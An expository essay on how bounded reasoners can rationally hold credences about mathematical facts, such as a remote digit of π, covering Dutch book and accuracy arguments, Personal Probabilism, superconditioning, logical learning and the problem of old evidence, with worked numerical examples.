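# Rational credence about mathematical and logical facts for bounded reasoners

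## How can anyone be uncertain about a mathematical fact?

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Somebody with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow would regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Probability theory is the standard account of how credences should fit together and change with new evidence. It works well for rain, elections and card games, but badly for mathematics. Mathematicians are more confident in some unproved conjectures than in others, and programmers have hunches about what a piece of code will output, even though logic alone fixes the answer in both cases. Doubt that reasoning or computing could remove without any new observation is called logical uncertainty. Since about 1950 statisticians and philosophers, and later computer scientists, have asked what credences a bounded reasoner (a person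 or program with limited time, memory and computing power) should hold in mathematical and logical claims.

### A digit and a program

Someone who has never looked up the 87,653rd decimal digit of π will put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the same digit to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an onlooker knows exactly which program a computer runs but is unsure of the output because the input depends on an unseen coin toss. This uncertainty is empirical, because someone has to look at the coin to find out how it fell. Now suppose the program takes no input and works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. The onlooker starts with a probability of one half that it is odd and, after thinking about π for long enough, ends at 0 or 1 without having learned anything new about the outside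 world.

Most practical cases mix empirical and logical uncertainty. A programmer who wonders whether a new release will crash does not know what users will type and has not traced what the code does with everything they might type.

The 87,653rd digit of π is easy to find with a laptop. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers the digit in place 10^100, which nobody has the resources to compute. Even so, people give each possible value a credence of one in ten, and they did so in 2016 although nobody had proved that each digit appears equally often in π in the long run. Yuan's other example is a large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. N is either prime or not, but a sensible first credence that it is prime is 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

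Programs can also be uncertain about mathematical facts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes AI agents that read one another's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Some designs act only on proof, but an agent may not find a proof of the required statement within its computing budget. A credence that the other agent will cooperate would give it a basis for deciding before it has a proof.

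### What the axioms require

Pr(A) is the credence in A. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, every logical truth has credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

A law about entailment follows. Suppose A entails B. Then B can be true in only two ways: along with A, or without it. Those two cases exclude each other, so

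Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A).

The last term is at least 0, so Pr(B) is at least Pr(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an everyday example: nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose D is true. Garrabrant and colleagues give a brief version of the derivation that follows.

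1. D is a truth of arithmetic, so there is no possibility in which D is false.
2. There is then no possibility in which 1+1=2 and D is false. In the logician's sense, 1+1=2 entails D.
3. By the law above, Pr(D) is at least Pr(1+1=2).
4. A coherent reasoner is certain that 1+1=2, and so must be certain of D.

If D is false, the same steps apply to its negation, so Pr(D) has to be 0. A credence of one in ten therefore violates the axioms whether D is true or false.

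Logical omniscience is certainty in every logical truth and in every consequence of what one is certain of. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. The first proof Andrew Wiles presented publicly contained an error, so a little doubt would have been reasonable.

D belongs to arithmetic and not to pure logic, but this leaves little room for uncertainty about it. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and the principle of induction (whatever holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of all of them). These axioms suffice to prove the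 value of any particular digit of π, so anyone who is coherent and certain of the axioms is certain of every digit. Yuan supports this with a theorem, which he credits to Haim Gaifman, that coherent credences that give the axioms 1 amount to a probability distribution over the structures in which the axioms hold. A provable sentence holds in all of those structures, so its credence is 1. Someone with such credences can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

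### The case for the axioms, and where it gives out

There are good arguments against dropping the axioms. The older one uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable to a person by that person's own credences but together lose money in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. This person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

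The case of D is less clear. A person with credence 0.1 in D will sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if D is true. If D is true, the seller loses 90 cents, and since D could not have been false, this counts as a sure loss. Yet a bookmaker who has not worked out the digit does not know which side of the bet to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes different senses of a sure loss. If somebody must be able to foresee the loss, a person can break the axioms without being open to one. If a mechanical procedure must be able to identify it, there is another problem, because no procedure decides in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. The same entry considers someone who must post odds on a sentence known to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. A wild guess of 0 or 1 might avoid a sure loss, while 0.5 cannot, yet it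 would be strange to call the guesser more rational.

The newer argument uses accuracy instead of money. The Brier score of a credence is the square of its distance from the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.1 in D scores 0.01 if D is false and 0.81 if D is true. Someone who holds that credence expects a score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. They would expect a score of 0.10 from switching to 0 and 0.25 from switching to 0.5, and no other credence would give less than 0.09. A score is called proper if nobody expects to improve it by switching to a credence other than their own.

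The two scores of the person with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 add up to 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Subtracting 0.025 from each credence makes them sum to 1 and lowers the totals to 0.15125 and 1.05125, a small improvement in both cases. The incoherent credences are accuracy-dominated, meaning that some other set is more accurate in every world considered. Whether a credence of 0.1 in D is dominated by a credence of 1 depends on which worlds are considered. If arithmetic is true in all of them, so is D, and a credence of 1 is always more accurate. But if, for somebody who has not done the calculation, worlds in which the digit is a 3 also count, then 0.1 is more accurate in those worlds.

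Calibration is a less demanding test. Of the claims to which a calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% are true. The test applies to mathematics unchanged, since one can collect a forecaster's credences, compute the answers and count how many claims were true. But a person can pass it without knowing anything about the subject. For each decimal place of π there are ten claims, one for each possible digit, and exactly one is true. Someone who gives 0.1 to every such claim is perfectly calibrated. Calibration can therefore reveal bad credences, but another measure is needed to reward knowledge.

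### Why not compute it first?

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The π example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained in 1967 that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the example the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which later appeared in a collection (Hacking 1988).

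For example, suppose the ticket on D costs 10 cents and pays a dollar. Knowing the digit in advance helps only in the one case in ten where the ticket wins, and the profit is then 90 cents, so the knowledge is worth 9 cents. If finding the digit costs more than that, it isn't worth doing. But this calculation used a credence of one in ten in D, so to decide sensibly whether to compute the digit, a reasoner needs the kind of credence that the axioms forbid.

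In Savage's example, a method exists but takes too much effort to use. Hacking saw that there are also cases where nobody knows a method for finding out whether a hypothesis follows from the evidence, or where somebody does but the person deciding has no access to it. Conjectures are like this. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the twin prime conjecture, according to which infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, they were tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture, but they had to judge how much to raise it without a known computation that would settle it first.

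Theoretical work usually measures the difficulty of a computation by how its running time grows with the size of the task. A method counts as efficient if the time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while looking for a divisor of an n-digit number by trying every candidate up to its square root takes about 10^(n/2). For hundred-digit numbers, that is 10,000 steps compared with 10^50. The criterion is crude, since a running time of n^50 also counts as efficient, but it does separate methods that scale from those that don't.

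### Omniscience as an ideal, and a different diagnosis

Many Bayesians see no need to change their theory. Some treat logical omniscience as a harmless simplification, much as ecologists treat the size of an animal population as a continuous quantity. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends the stronger view that perfect rationality requires omniscience, using an example from David Christensen. Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but does not conclude that she is in danger. Cherry does not conclude this either, but only because she has no idea where Kelly is. Smithies argues that only Kelly has reasoned badly, and that removing every lapse like hers leads, in the limit, to omniscience. Dogramaci replies that Kelly's lapse is a failing because she ought to care whether she is in danger, and that nobody has a comparable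 duty to derive every theorem. Even if Smithies is right, the ideal gives little guidance to anyone who falls short of it. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, accepts that ideal agents are coherent, but notes that such an agent is certain of logical truths without proving them and does not need reasoning to extend its knowledge. A bounded reasoner has to rely mostly on reasoning to learn these truths.

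In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz suggests that the real problem is how agents store and retrieve information. Some apparent ignorance of necessary truths is only ignorance of words, as when someone knows how warm it is but not what "50 degrees Fahrenheit" means. A harder case is a weak chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. If someone explains the mate step by step, no step is news to the player, who had all the information but failed to put it together. Schwarz sees no point in saying that the player gave some credence to an impossible world where the move was safe, since it is unclear what that world would be like or whether the bishop would be unable to move in it. Models that split a mind into separate stores of information come closer, but they do not explain why someone can combine two or three facts but not seven or eight.

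For chess this diagnosis is convincing, but it does not yet yield any numbers, and Schwarz doubts that a tidy general model of retrieval exists. Meanwhile, the player has limited time to move, and the person offered a ticket on D has to decide whether to accept it. Both have to act on what they have worked out so far, and we can ask which credences would serve them best until they have worked out more.

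The answers fall into three families. Accuracy criteria score credences by their distance from the truth, but compare them only across personally possible worlds, the ones the reasoner has not yet ruled out by observation or thought. Other criteria require credences to agree with what has been proved, either everything a set of axioms proves or only the proofs found so far. The third family keeps the ban on Dutch books but applies it only to bettors whose strategies can be computed efficiently, which is the idea behind the logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues.

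## What does accuracy require of someone who has not done the proofs?

The accuracy argument began as an attempt to justify the probability axioms without appealing to bets. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) objected that a sure loss of money does not show that incoherent credences describe the world inaccurately, and set out to prove that they do.

Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, and borrows a distinction between estimates and guesses from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A guess is meant to be exactly right, so 3.27 would be a silly guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in ten attempts. It may still be a good estimate, because an estimate only has to be close. Similarly, let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit can sensibly estimate D's truth value as 0.1, even though they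 know it is either 0 or 1.

### Why incoherent credences lose accuracy

We can plot a pair of credences in a claim X and its negation as a point in the plane. There are two logically possible worlds, one where X is true and the truth values are (1, 0), and one where X is false and they are (0, 1). The coherent pairs are those that add up to 1, and they form the line segment between these two points.

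Joyce's example is a person with credences (0.6, 0.2), a point that lies below the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.7, 0.3). The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so Pythagoras' theorem applies. For either world,

squared distance from (0.6, 0.2) = squared distance from (0.7, 0.3) + 0.02.

The squared distance to a world is the Brier score summed over the two claims. If X is true, the incoherent person's pair scores 0.20 and the other pair scores 0.18. If X is false, the scores are 1.00 and 0.98, so the incoherent person does worse by 0.02 in both cases.

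The same argument works with more claims, each of which adds a dimension. Each world is represented by a list of 0s and 1s, one for each claim. The weighted averages of these lists form a solid shape with the worlds at its corners, and the coherent credences are exactly the points of this shape. Moving from a point outside the shape to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to every corner. This is one half of a theorem that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

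The other half of the theorem is that nothing dominates a point in the shape. Suppose a person's credences are a weighted average of the worlds. If we average the Brier scores of any rival set of credences over the worlds, using the same weights, the result is higher than the average for the person's own credences, because the Brier score is proper. The rival must therefore do worse in at least one world. Joel Predd and colleagues showed in 2009 that the theorem holds for every continuous proper score that adds up the penalties for separate claims.

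The choice of score matters. Suppose the penalty were plain distance instead of its square, so that a credence of 0.6 in a truth costs 0.4. Then (0.6, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) both score 0.6 if X is true and 1.4 if X is false, so the incoherent pair is no less accurate. For any pair of credences, the two totals add up to 2, so no pair can dominate another. Joyce excludes plain distance with Weak Convexity, one of his six axioms about measures of inaccuracy. It requires that if two different sets of credences are equally accurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher objected that two of the six axioms are implausible and that the argument fails without them.

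Later versions of the argument start from propriety instead. Plain distance is not proper. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 from keeping it and only 0.40 from switching to 1, so the score rewards exaggeration. But propriety also has a drawback, because its definition assumes that a person who gives 0.6 to a claim gives 0.4 to its being false. Joyce had refused to build on expected accuracy because he held that expectations only make sense for people whose credences are already coherent.

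Joyce also shows that moving credences closer to the truth can worsen their calibration, though not their Brier score. If the first two of four claims are true and the last two are false, credences of one half in all four are perfectly calibrated, while credences of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0 are slightly miscalibrated.

### Which worlds count?

So far, the list has included only worlds that logic allows. Suppose we add a third world to Joyce's example, in which X and its negation are both false, so the truth values are (0, 0). The weighted averages of the three worlds' truth values now fill a triangle. The pair (0.6, 0.2) lies inside it, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so no other pair dominates it any more. The pair (0.7, 0.3) is still more accurate in the first two worlds, but in the new one its squared error is 0.58, compared with 0.40 for (0.6, 0.2).

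Dethier, in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, uses cases like this to show that the argument supports the probability axioms only for someone who has already excluded every world that breaks classical logic. Dethier argues that the impossibility of such worlds is not enough to justify excluding them. On a common view, whales could not have failed to be mammals, even though people needed evidence to find out that they are. If impossibility were enough to exclude a world, rationality would require even people with no evidence about whales to be certain that they are mammals. This fact and logical truths both hold in every possible world, so the difference between them lies in the kind of evidence needed to know them. A concern for truth alone therefore can't justify excluding worlds that break classical logic without also excluding worlds where whales are not mammals,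 as the traditional argument needs it to.

This seems right, and it removes the main reason to think that accuracy requires anyone to be certain of D. Hacking had already found the same gap in the Dutch book argument. A sure loss is a loss in every world on some list, and Hacking proposed that the list should contain every world that is still personally possible for the bettor. Richard Pettigrew extended the proposal to accuracy. As Dethier explains, the result is a weaker norm that Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism.

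Let W be the set of worlds that are personally possible for someone at a given time, and let v_w(X) be the truth value of X in world w. The credences c satisfy Personal Probabilism if there are weights λ_w, none of them negative and all together adding up to 1, such that

c(X) = Σ λ_w v_w(X)

for every claim X in which the person has a credence, where the sum runs over the worlds in W. De Finetti's theorem carries over at once, because its proof works for any list of worlds. Credences that fit the formula are undominated across W, and for any others there is a rival that is more accurate in every world the person has left open. Classical truth values are not essential either. Robbie Williams proved in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) that on Joyce's assumptions rational credences are weighted averages of truth-value assignments under other logics too.

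The norm can be applied without saying what impossible worlds would be like, which Schwarz complained nobody can do. A world here is just a row of 0s and 1s, one for each sentence in which the person has a credence, and a row can be open to someone who has not noticed that the sentences conflict. The drawback, as Dethier points out, is that some of these rows could not possibly be the truth, so closeness to them is not closeness to a possible truth. The score instead measures how well people are doing from their own point of view. This is arguably more useful for a bounded reasoner, because the reasoner is in a position to see the advantage of a rival set of credences that is better in every open world.

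Dogramaci suspects that norms of this kind end up requiring nothing of anyone. The theorem also assumes that a claim's truth does not depend on the credence in it, which is false of some predictions about oneself. But it is easy to work out what the norm requires in a given case.

### Three sentences

Suppose someone has credences in only three long formulas, A, B and C. C is the formula "A or B", but the person has not yet looked at how the three are built, so all eight ways of assigning truth values to them are open. The person first discovers that C is "A or B", and then that A and B cannot both be true.

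| A | B | C | Open after the first discovery | Open after the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

At the start, any credences are permissible. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in C. We can find suitable weights for the worlds by treating the three sentences as if they were independent. The world in which all three are true then gets 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09, and we calculate the other weights in the same way. This method works for any three credences. So even though A entails C, a person who is more confident of A than of C makes no mistake that they could detect.

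After the first discovery four worlds remain, and the weights follow from the credences:

- both A and B true: c(A) + c(B) − c(C)
- only A true: c(C) − c(B)
- only B true: c(C) − c(A)
- neither true: 1 − c(C)

None of these weights may be negative, so the norm requires c(C) to be at least as high as c(A) and c(B), and no higher than their sum. The probability axioms impose the same constraints on any "A or B". Credences of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in C satisfy these constraints, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.

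After the second discovery the first of those weights has to be zero, so c(C) must equal c(A) + c(B). Now 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 fail, because 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 0.8. The nearest credences that satisfy the equation are about 0.433, 0.233 and 0.667, and they win in every world that is left:

| Open world | Brier score of (0.5, 0.3, 0.6) | Brier score of (0.433, 0.233, 0.667) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A true | 0.500 | 0.487 |
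| Only B true | 0.900 | 0.887 |
| Neither true | 0.700 | 0.687 |

A bookmaker who has made the same two discoveries can exploit the same mistake. The person will pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, pay $30 for a similar ticket on B, and sell one on C for $60, which leaves them $20 down. If A or B is true, they collect $100 but owe it to the buyer of the ticket on C, and if neither is true, no ticket pays. They therefore lose $20 in each of the three open worlds. Before the discoveries, the loss was not guaranteed, because the same bets would have made an $80 profit in a world where only A is true. De Finetti's theorem shows that, in general, the credences that avoid a sure loss across a list of worlds are the same ones that avoid accuracy dominance across it.

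### Learning a logical fact

Personal Probabilism applies to credences at one moment and doesn't cover how they should change when someone learns a proof. The table of Brier scores is a poor guide to this. In the winning credences, confidence in C rises from 0.6 to 0.667, but the person has just learned that A and B are never true together. That rules out a world where C was true, which is hardly a reason to become more confident of C.

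A better method goes back to the weights from before the second discovery, which were 0.2 for both A and B, 0.3 for only A, 0.1 for only B and 0.4 for neither. Deleting the first and dividing the others by 0.8, so that they add up to 1 again, gives new credences of 0.375 in A, 0.125 in B and 0.5 in C. These satisfy the equation, and the credence in C has gone down. They do not dominate the old credences, since they score worse if A is true (0.656 against 0.500), so they need a justification other than dominance.

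In the simplest cases, this method is conditioning, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. A person who becomes certain of a sentence E sets their new credence in X to Pr(X and E)/Pr(E). This works for logical facts whenever the person already had a credence in E. Someone who gives each possible value of the 87,653rd digit of π a credence of 0.1, and then learns from a program that the digit is odd, should raise their credence in D from 0.1 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

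The discovery that C is "A or B" does not fit this rule. The person had credences only in A, B and C, none of which states what C means. They could add a fourth sentence, "C is true just when A or B is", but this doubles the number of rows, and they would have to work out how the new sentence's truth value depends on those of the other three. None of the four sentences expresses that discovery. At some point the person has to rule out worlds directly, without learning a sentence to which they had given a credence.

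Pettigrew's rule for this is superconditioning, which Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, describe as a slight generalisation of conditioning. Suppose a piece of reasoning will tell someone which of several groups of worlds, E₁ to E_k, contains the actual one. A plan assigns new credences c_i to each possible result E_i. The plan is a superconditioning plan for the old credences c if a single set of weights produces both:

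- c(X) = Σ λ_w v_w(X), with the sum over all the open worlds
- c_i(X) = Σ λ_w v_w(X) / Σ λ_w, with both sums over the worlds in E_i only

The second equation applies whenever the worlds in E_i have some weight between them.

For example, suppose someone knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. They are about to draw up a truth table that will show whether A and B are true together.

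| World | Weight before | Weight after learning "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

If the answer is "not both", the new credences are 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in C. If it is "both", all three become 1.

The argument for the rule is based on the total inaccuracy of the old credences and the plan. In each world, this total is the inaccuracy of the old credences plus the inaccuracy of the new credences that the plan prescribes there. Unless the plan is a superconditioning plan, some other pair of credences and plan has a lower total in every world. Similarly, unless the plan has this form, a bookmaker can guarantee an overall profit by placing some bets before the discovery and some after it.

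In the truth-table example the credences fix the weights, so there is only one acceptable plan. Other cases can allow more than one. Suppose a person has the same credences of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4 at the earlier stage, when all eight worlds are open, and then discovers what C is. If the weights treat the three sentences as independent, the new credences are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. But the weights in the table also produce the old credences, and they give nothing to the four worlds that the discovery removes, so with those weights the credences stay the same. Both responses are permissible, because a person's credences in three sentences do not contain enough information to settle how they should react to finding out what one of the sentences means.

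Staffel and De Bona find a weakness in Pettigrew's argument for superconditioning. It checks for losses only in the worlds that remain after the learning, so it says nothing about people who have become certain of something false. In mathematics this is a live worry, as Wiles's first proof showed. Their example concerns ordinary conditioning. Someone has a credence of 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E", so that conditioning on E would take X to 0.5. Instead they plan to move to 0.4. They make three bets:

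1. They pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if X and E are both true.
2. They pay 8 cents for a ticket worth 40 cents if E is false.
3. On becoming certain of E, they sell a ticket on X, worth a dollar, for 40 cents.

If E is true, the first and third tickets cancel out and the person loses 8 cents. But if E is false, and both the person and the bookmaker have wrongly become certain that it is true, the second ticket pays. The person then makes 32 cents if X is false and loses 68 cents if X is true, so the loss is no longer sure.

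The philosopher Michael Rescorla had closed this gap for ordinary conditioning. The bookmaker makes the third bet void if E is false, and the person loses 8 cents in every case. Staffel and De Bona give an argument for superconditioning that likewise covers all the worlds that were open before the learning. A mathematician who relies on a faulty lemma should therefore still revise their other credences by the rule. The conclusion also covers people who become certain of an obvious contradiction, and Staffel and De Bona are unsure whether a rule that permits this still describes rationality. They consider five interpretations, reject two, and leave the reader to choose among the other three.

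### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

Philosophers of science came to logical learning by another route. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, for a given person, if Pr(H given E) is higher than Pr(H). In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that this account has trouble with evidence that people already have. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly over time, and astronomers had established an anomaly in this shift more than half a century before 1915. In that year Einstein argued for his new equations of gravity on the ground that they explained it. By then the anomaly was certain. But if Pr(E) = 1, then

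Pr(H given E) = Pr(H and E)/Pr(E) = Pr(H),

so Mercury's orbit should not have raised Einstein's confidence at all.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, blames the problem of old evidence on the assumption of logical omniscience. A logically omniscient physicist would see at once everything that a new theory entails, so their first credence in it would already take Mercury's orbit into account. Einstein had to work out that his theory entailed the known facts about the orbit, and on Garber's view this discovery is what raised his confidence. Garber expects no such increase when a scientist builds a theory to fit a known fact and knows from the start that it will. Garber also finds it absurd that a Bayesian may be ignorant of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress but not of the smallest prime above a million.

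We cannot model Einstein's discovery that H entails E by removing worlds directly. If H and E are the only sentences, the discovery removes the world in which H is true and E is false. Einstein was already certain of E, so that world had zero credence and removing it changes nothing. We therefore have to add a third sentence, "H entails E", with its own credence.

Garber's construction, often known as local Bayesianism, provides one. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, sets it out. It starts from a simple language whose sentences combine by "and", "or" and "not", and adds a new sentence "A entails B" for every pair of sentences A and B. The new sentences have no internal structure as far as the axioms are concerned, so a coherent person can give them any credences between 0 and 1. One extra rule links them to their parts:

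Pr(A and B and "A entails B") = Pr(A and "A entails B").

Anyone who is certain of A and of "A entails B" must be certain of B. This rule gives no weight to worlds in which A and "A entails B" are true but B is false.

Here is how this could work for Einstein, using invented numbers. Suppose he is certain of E and assigns credence 0.15 to H and "H entails E" both being true, 0.05 to only H being true, 0.15 to only the entailment holding, and 0.65 to neither. His credence in H is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Conditioning on the entailment raises it to 0.15/0.30 = 0.50.

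But the same rules also allow weights of 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35. The credence in H is again 0.20, and learning that H entails E lowers it to 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. Garber has shown that old evidence can raise confidence in a new theory through a logical discovery. Showing that it should do so takes a further argument. Eells notes that Garber offers little argument for this step, while Jeffrey concentrated on it. Eells accepts the general strategy but thinks neither part has been adequately worked out. The extra rule is also weak, because it would still hold if "entails" meant only "and".

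A second puzzle about Mercury is that its orbit still counts as evidence for Einstein's theory, even though physicists today learn nothing new from it. Garber suggests that it counts because it would raise their confidence in the theory if they had not already known about it. Eells doubts that there is always an answer to what someone's credence would have been without the evidence. If knowing a fact E once saved someone's life, they would not be alive to have any credence without it. Eells proposes instead that E is evidence for a hypothesis H for a particular person if learning E once raised that person's credence in H.

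This makes the verdict depend on the order of discovery. Suppose the credence in H is 0.5 at first, 0.7 given E alone, 0.9 given F alone and 0.8 given both. E counts in favour of H for someone who learns it first, but against H for someone who learns it after F. Eells also gives an alternative from Brian Skyrms that removes this dependence. E counts in favour of H if, relative to the initial credences, all the evidence together supports H more than the evidence without E would. In the example, E does not count in favour of H, whether the person learned E or F first, because 0.8 is below 0.9.

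In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, proposed versions of Garber's solution in which the theory may explain the evidence without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* finds these versions either unsound or poorly motivated. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that no solution of Garber's type can succeed, and that classical Bayesianism can handle old evidence without any change. Even if Howson is right about Mercury, people still learn theorems and need a rule for revising their credences when they do.

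*Fragmentation and Old Evidence* argues that Garber's solution and the solution based on what people would have believed both already assume a fragmented mind, and that fragmentation alone solves the problem of old evidence. Schwarz said something similar about the chess player who overlooks a mate in two. By 1915 Einstein, for example, had the equations and the figures for Mercury but still had to put them together.

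## Does the accuracy account ask too little?

Under Personal Probabilism, if someone knows that the 87,653rd digit of π has exactly one of ten values, their credences in those values must add up to 1. A credence of 0.1 in each value satisfies the norm. So does a credence of 0.9 in D, the claim that the digit is a 7, with the other 0.1 shared equally among the nine remaining values. The equal credences have a total Brier score of 0.90 whatever the digit is. The unequal ones score 0.01 if the digit is a 7 and 1.79 if it is not, so neither set dominates the other.

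A person who has checked the first thousand decimals of π knows that 95 of them are sevens, and has ruled out every world in which those digits are different. But all ten values of the 87,653rd digit are still open, so the norm still allows a credence of 0.9 that it is a seven. The norm is even weaker for people who have worked out less. Someone who has ruled out nothing may have a credence of 0.9 in a sentence and also 0.9 in its negation.

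### Is the norm empty?

Dogramaci argues that nobody ever counts as irrational under a norm of this kind. The argument targets Robbie Williams's version, in which the open worlds are those that might be actual by the person's own lights. Suppose a student follows a correct proof, is certain of every premise and still doubts the conclusion. The student can truthfully say that, for them, the conclusion might be false, so a world where it is false is open. Or suppose someone gives a credence of 0.5 to rain tomorrow, 0.5 to snow and 0.75 to rain or snow. This looks like a mistake if the person thinks it can't do both, but we can always describe them as leaving open a day with both. Dogramaci thinks this description is always better, because attributing one more open world has no downside and lets us avoid calling anyone irrational.

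Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, replies that the argument shifts a quantifier. There may be no sentence of which everybody must be certain, but it does not follow that nobody must be certain of anything, just as many people can be in debt without there being one debt that everybody owes. Pettigrew has often derived the law that "if p then q" entails "if not q then not p", and so has ruled out every world in which it fails. The same reasoning would normally also produce certainty. If something interrupted that process and left Pettigrew with a credence of 0.5, that credence would violate the norm.

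The reply works if there is a fact about which worlds a person has ruled out, separate from the person's credences. There is clearly such a fact for a program that keeps a list of the sentences it has proved. It is less clear for people, and Pettigrew leaves open what ruling out a world consists in. One suggestion is that a person has ruled out a world if a reliable process of thought has led them to a set of worlds that excludes it. This is the kind of independent constraint that Dogramaci asked for, so the norm is not empty. But the reply only concerns people who have done the reasoning. It gives no reason to prefer a credence of 0.1 to one of 0.9 for somebody who has not computed the digit. That requires a further standard, such as a comparison with rivals that someone could compute in the same time.

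The norm is too demanding in another respect. Suppose someone has credences in a hundred sentences, S₁ to S₁₀₀, and over several months notices that S₁ entails S₂, that S₂ entails S₃, and so on up to S₁₀₀. Each discovery rules out the worlds in which one sentence is true and the next is false. Of the original 2^100 worlds, 101 are left, and in all of them S₁₀₀ is true if S₁ is. The norm now forbids more confidence in S₁ than in S₁₀₀, even if the person has never put the ninety-nine steps together. Pettigrew holds that nobody can rule out every world where a sentence is false without realising that they have done so. That is plausible when ruling them out takes one step, but not when it takes ninety-nine steps spread over several months.

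### When is it irrational not to think?

Since discoveries only add constraints, a person could satisfy Personal Probabilism by never reasoning. Hacking saw this objection in 1967 and answered it with a theorem that I. J. Good published the same year. Pettigrew develops Hacking's answer.

Suppose someone will choose between several options on Wednesday and can learn the answer to some question on Tuesday. Each possible answer, E₁ to E_k, corresponds to a group of open worlds. Let c(w) be the person's present credence in world w, and u(a, w) the value of option a in that world. Let a* be the option that looks best now, and a_i the one that will look best after conditioning on E_i. Good's theorem states that

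Σ_i Σ_{w in E_i} c(w) u(a_i, w) ≥ Σ_w c(w) u(a*, w).

The left side is the value the person now expects from learning first, and the right side is the value they expect from choosing without learning. After learning E_i, the person could still choose a*, so they will pick a_i only if it looks at least as good by their new credences. Averaging over the possible answers proves the theorem. The left side is strictly greater if some answer the person thinks possible would change which option looks best.

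Reasoning usually takes time and effort, so the practical rule is that a person must think whenever the expected benefit outweighs them. Suppose there is a $100 prize for correctly saying whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

| Credence that the digit is odd | Value of guessing now | Value of computing first | Most that computing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| 0.8 | $80 | $100 | $20 |
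| 0.99 | $99 | $100 | $1 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Someone with a credence of 0.5 should compute the digit if that costs less than $50. The rule also covers methods short of a full computation. A quick program that gets the parity right 80% of the time raises the value of the guess from $50 to $80, so running the program is worth up to $30. After running it, the person should pay at most $20 more for the exact answer.

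The rule fits everyday judgements quite well. Nobody who understands "or" and "not" has an excuse for doubting that "neither A nor B" entails "not A", because the entailment takes almost no effort to see. A harder law may take little effort for a logic teacher who has derived it many times but a lot for a first-year student, so doubting it can be irrational for the teacher and reasonable for the student.

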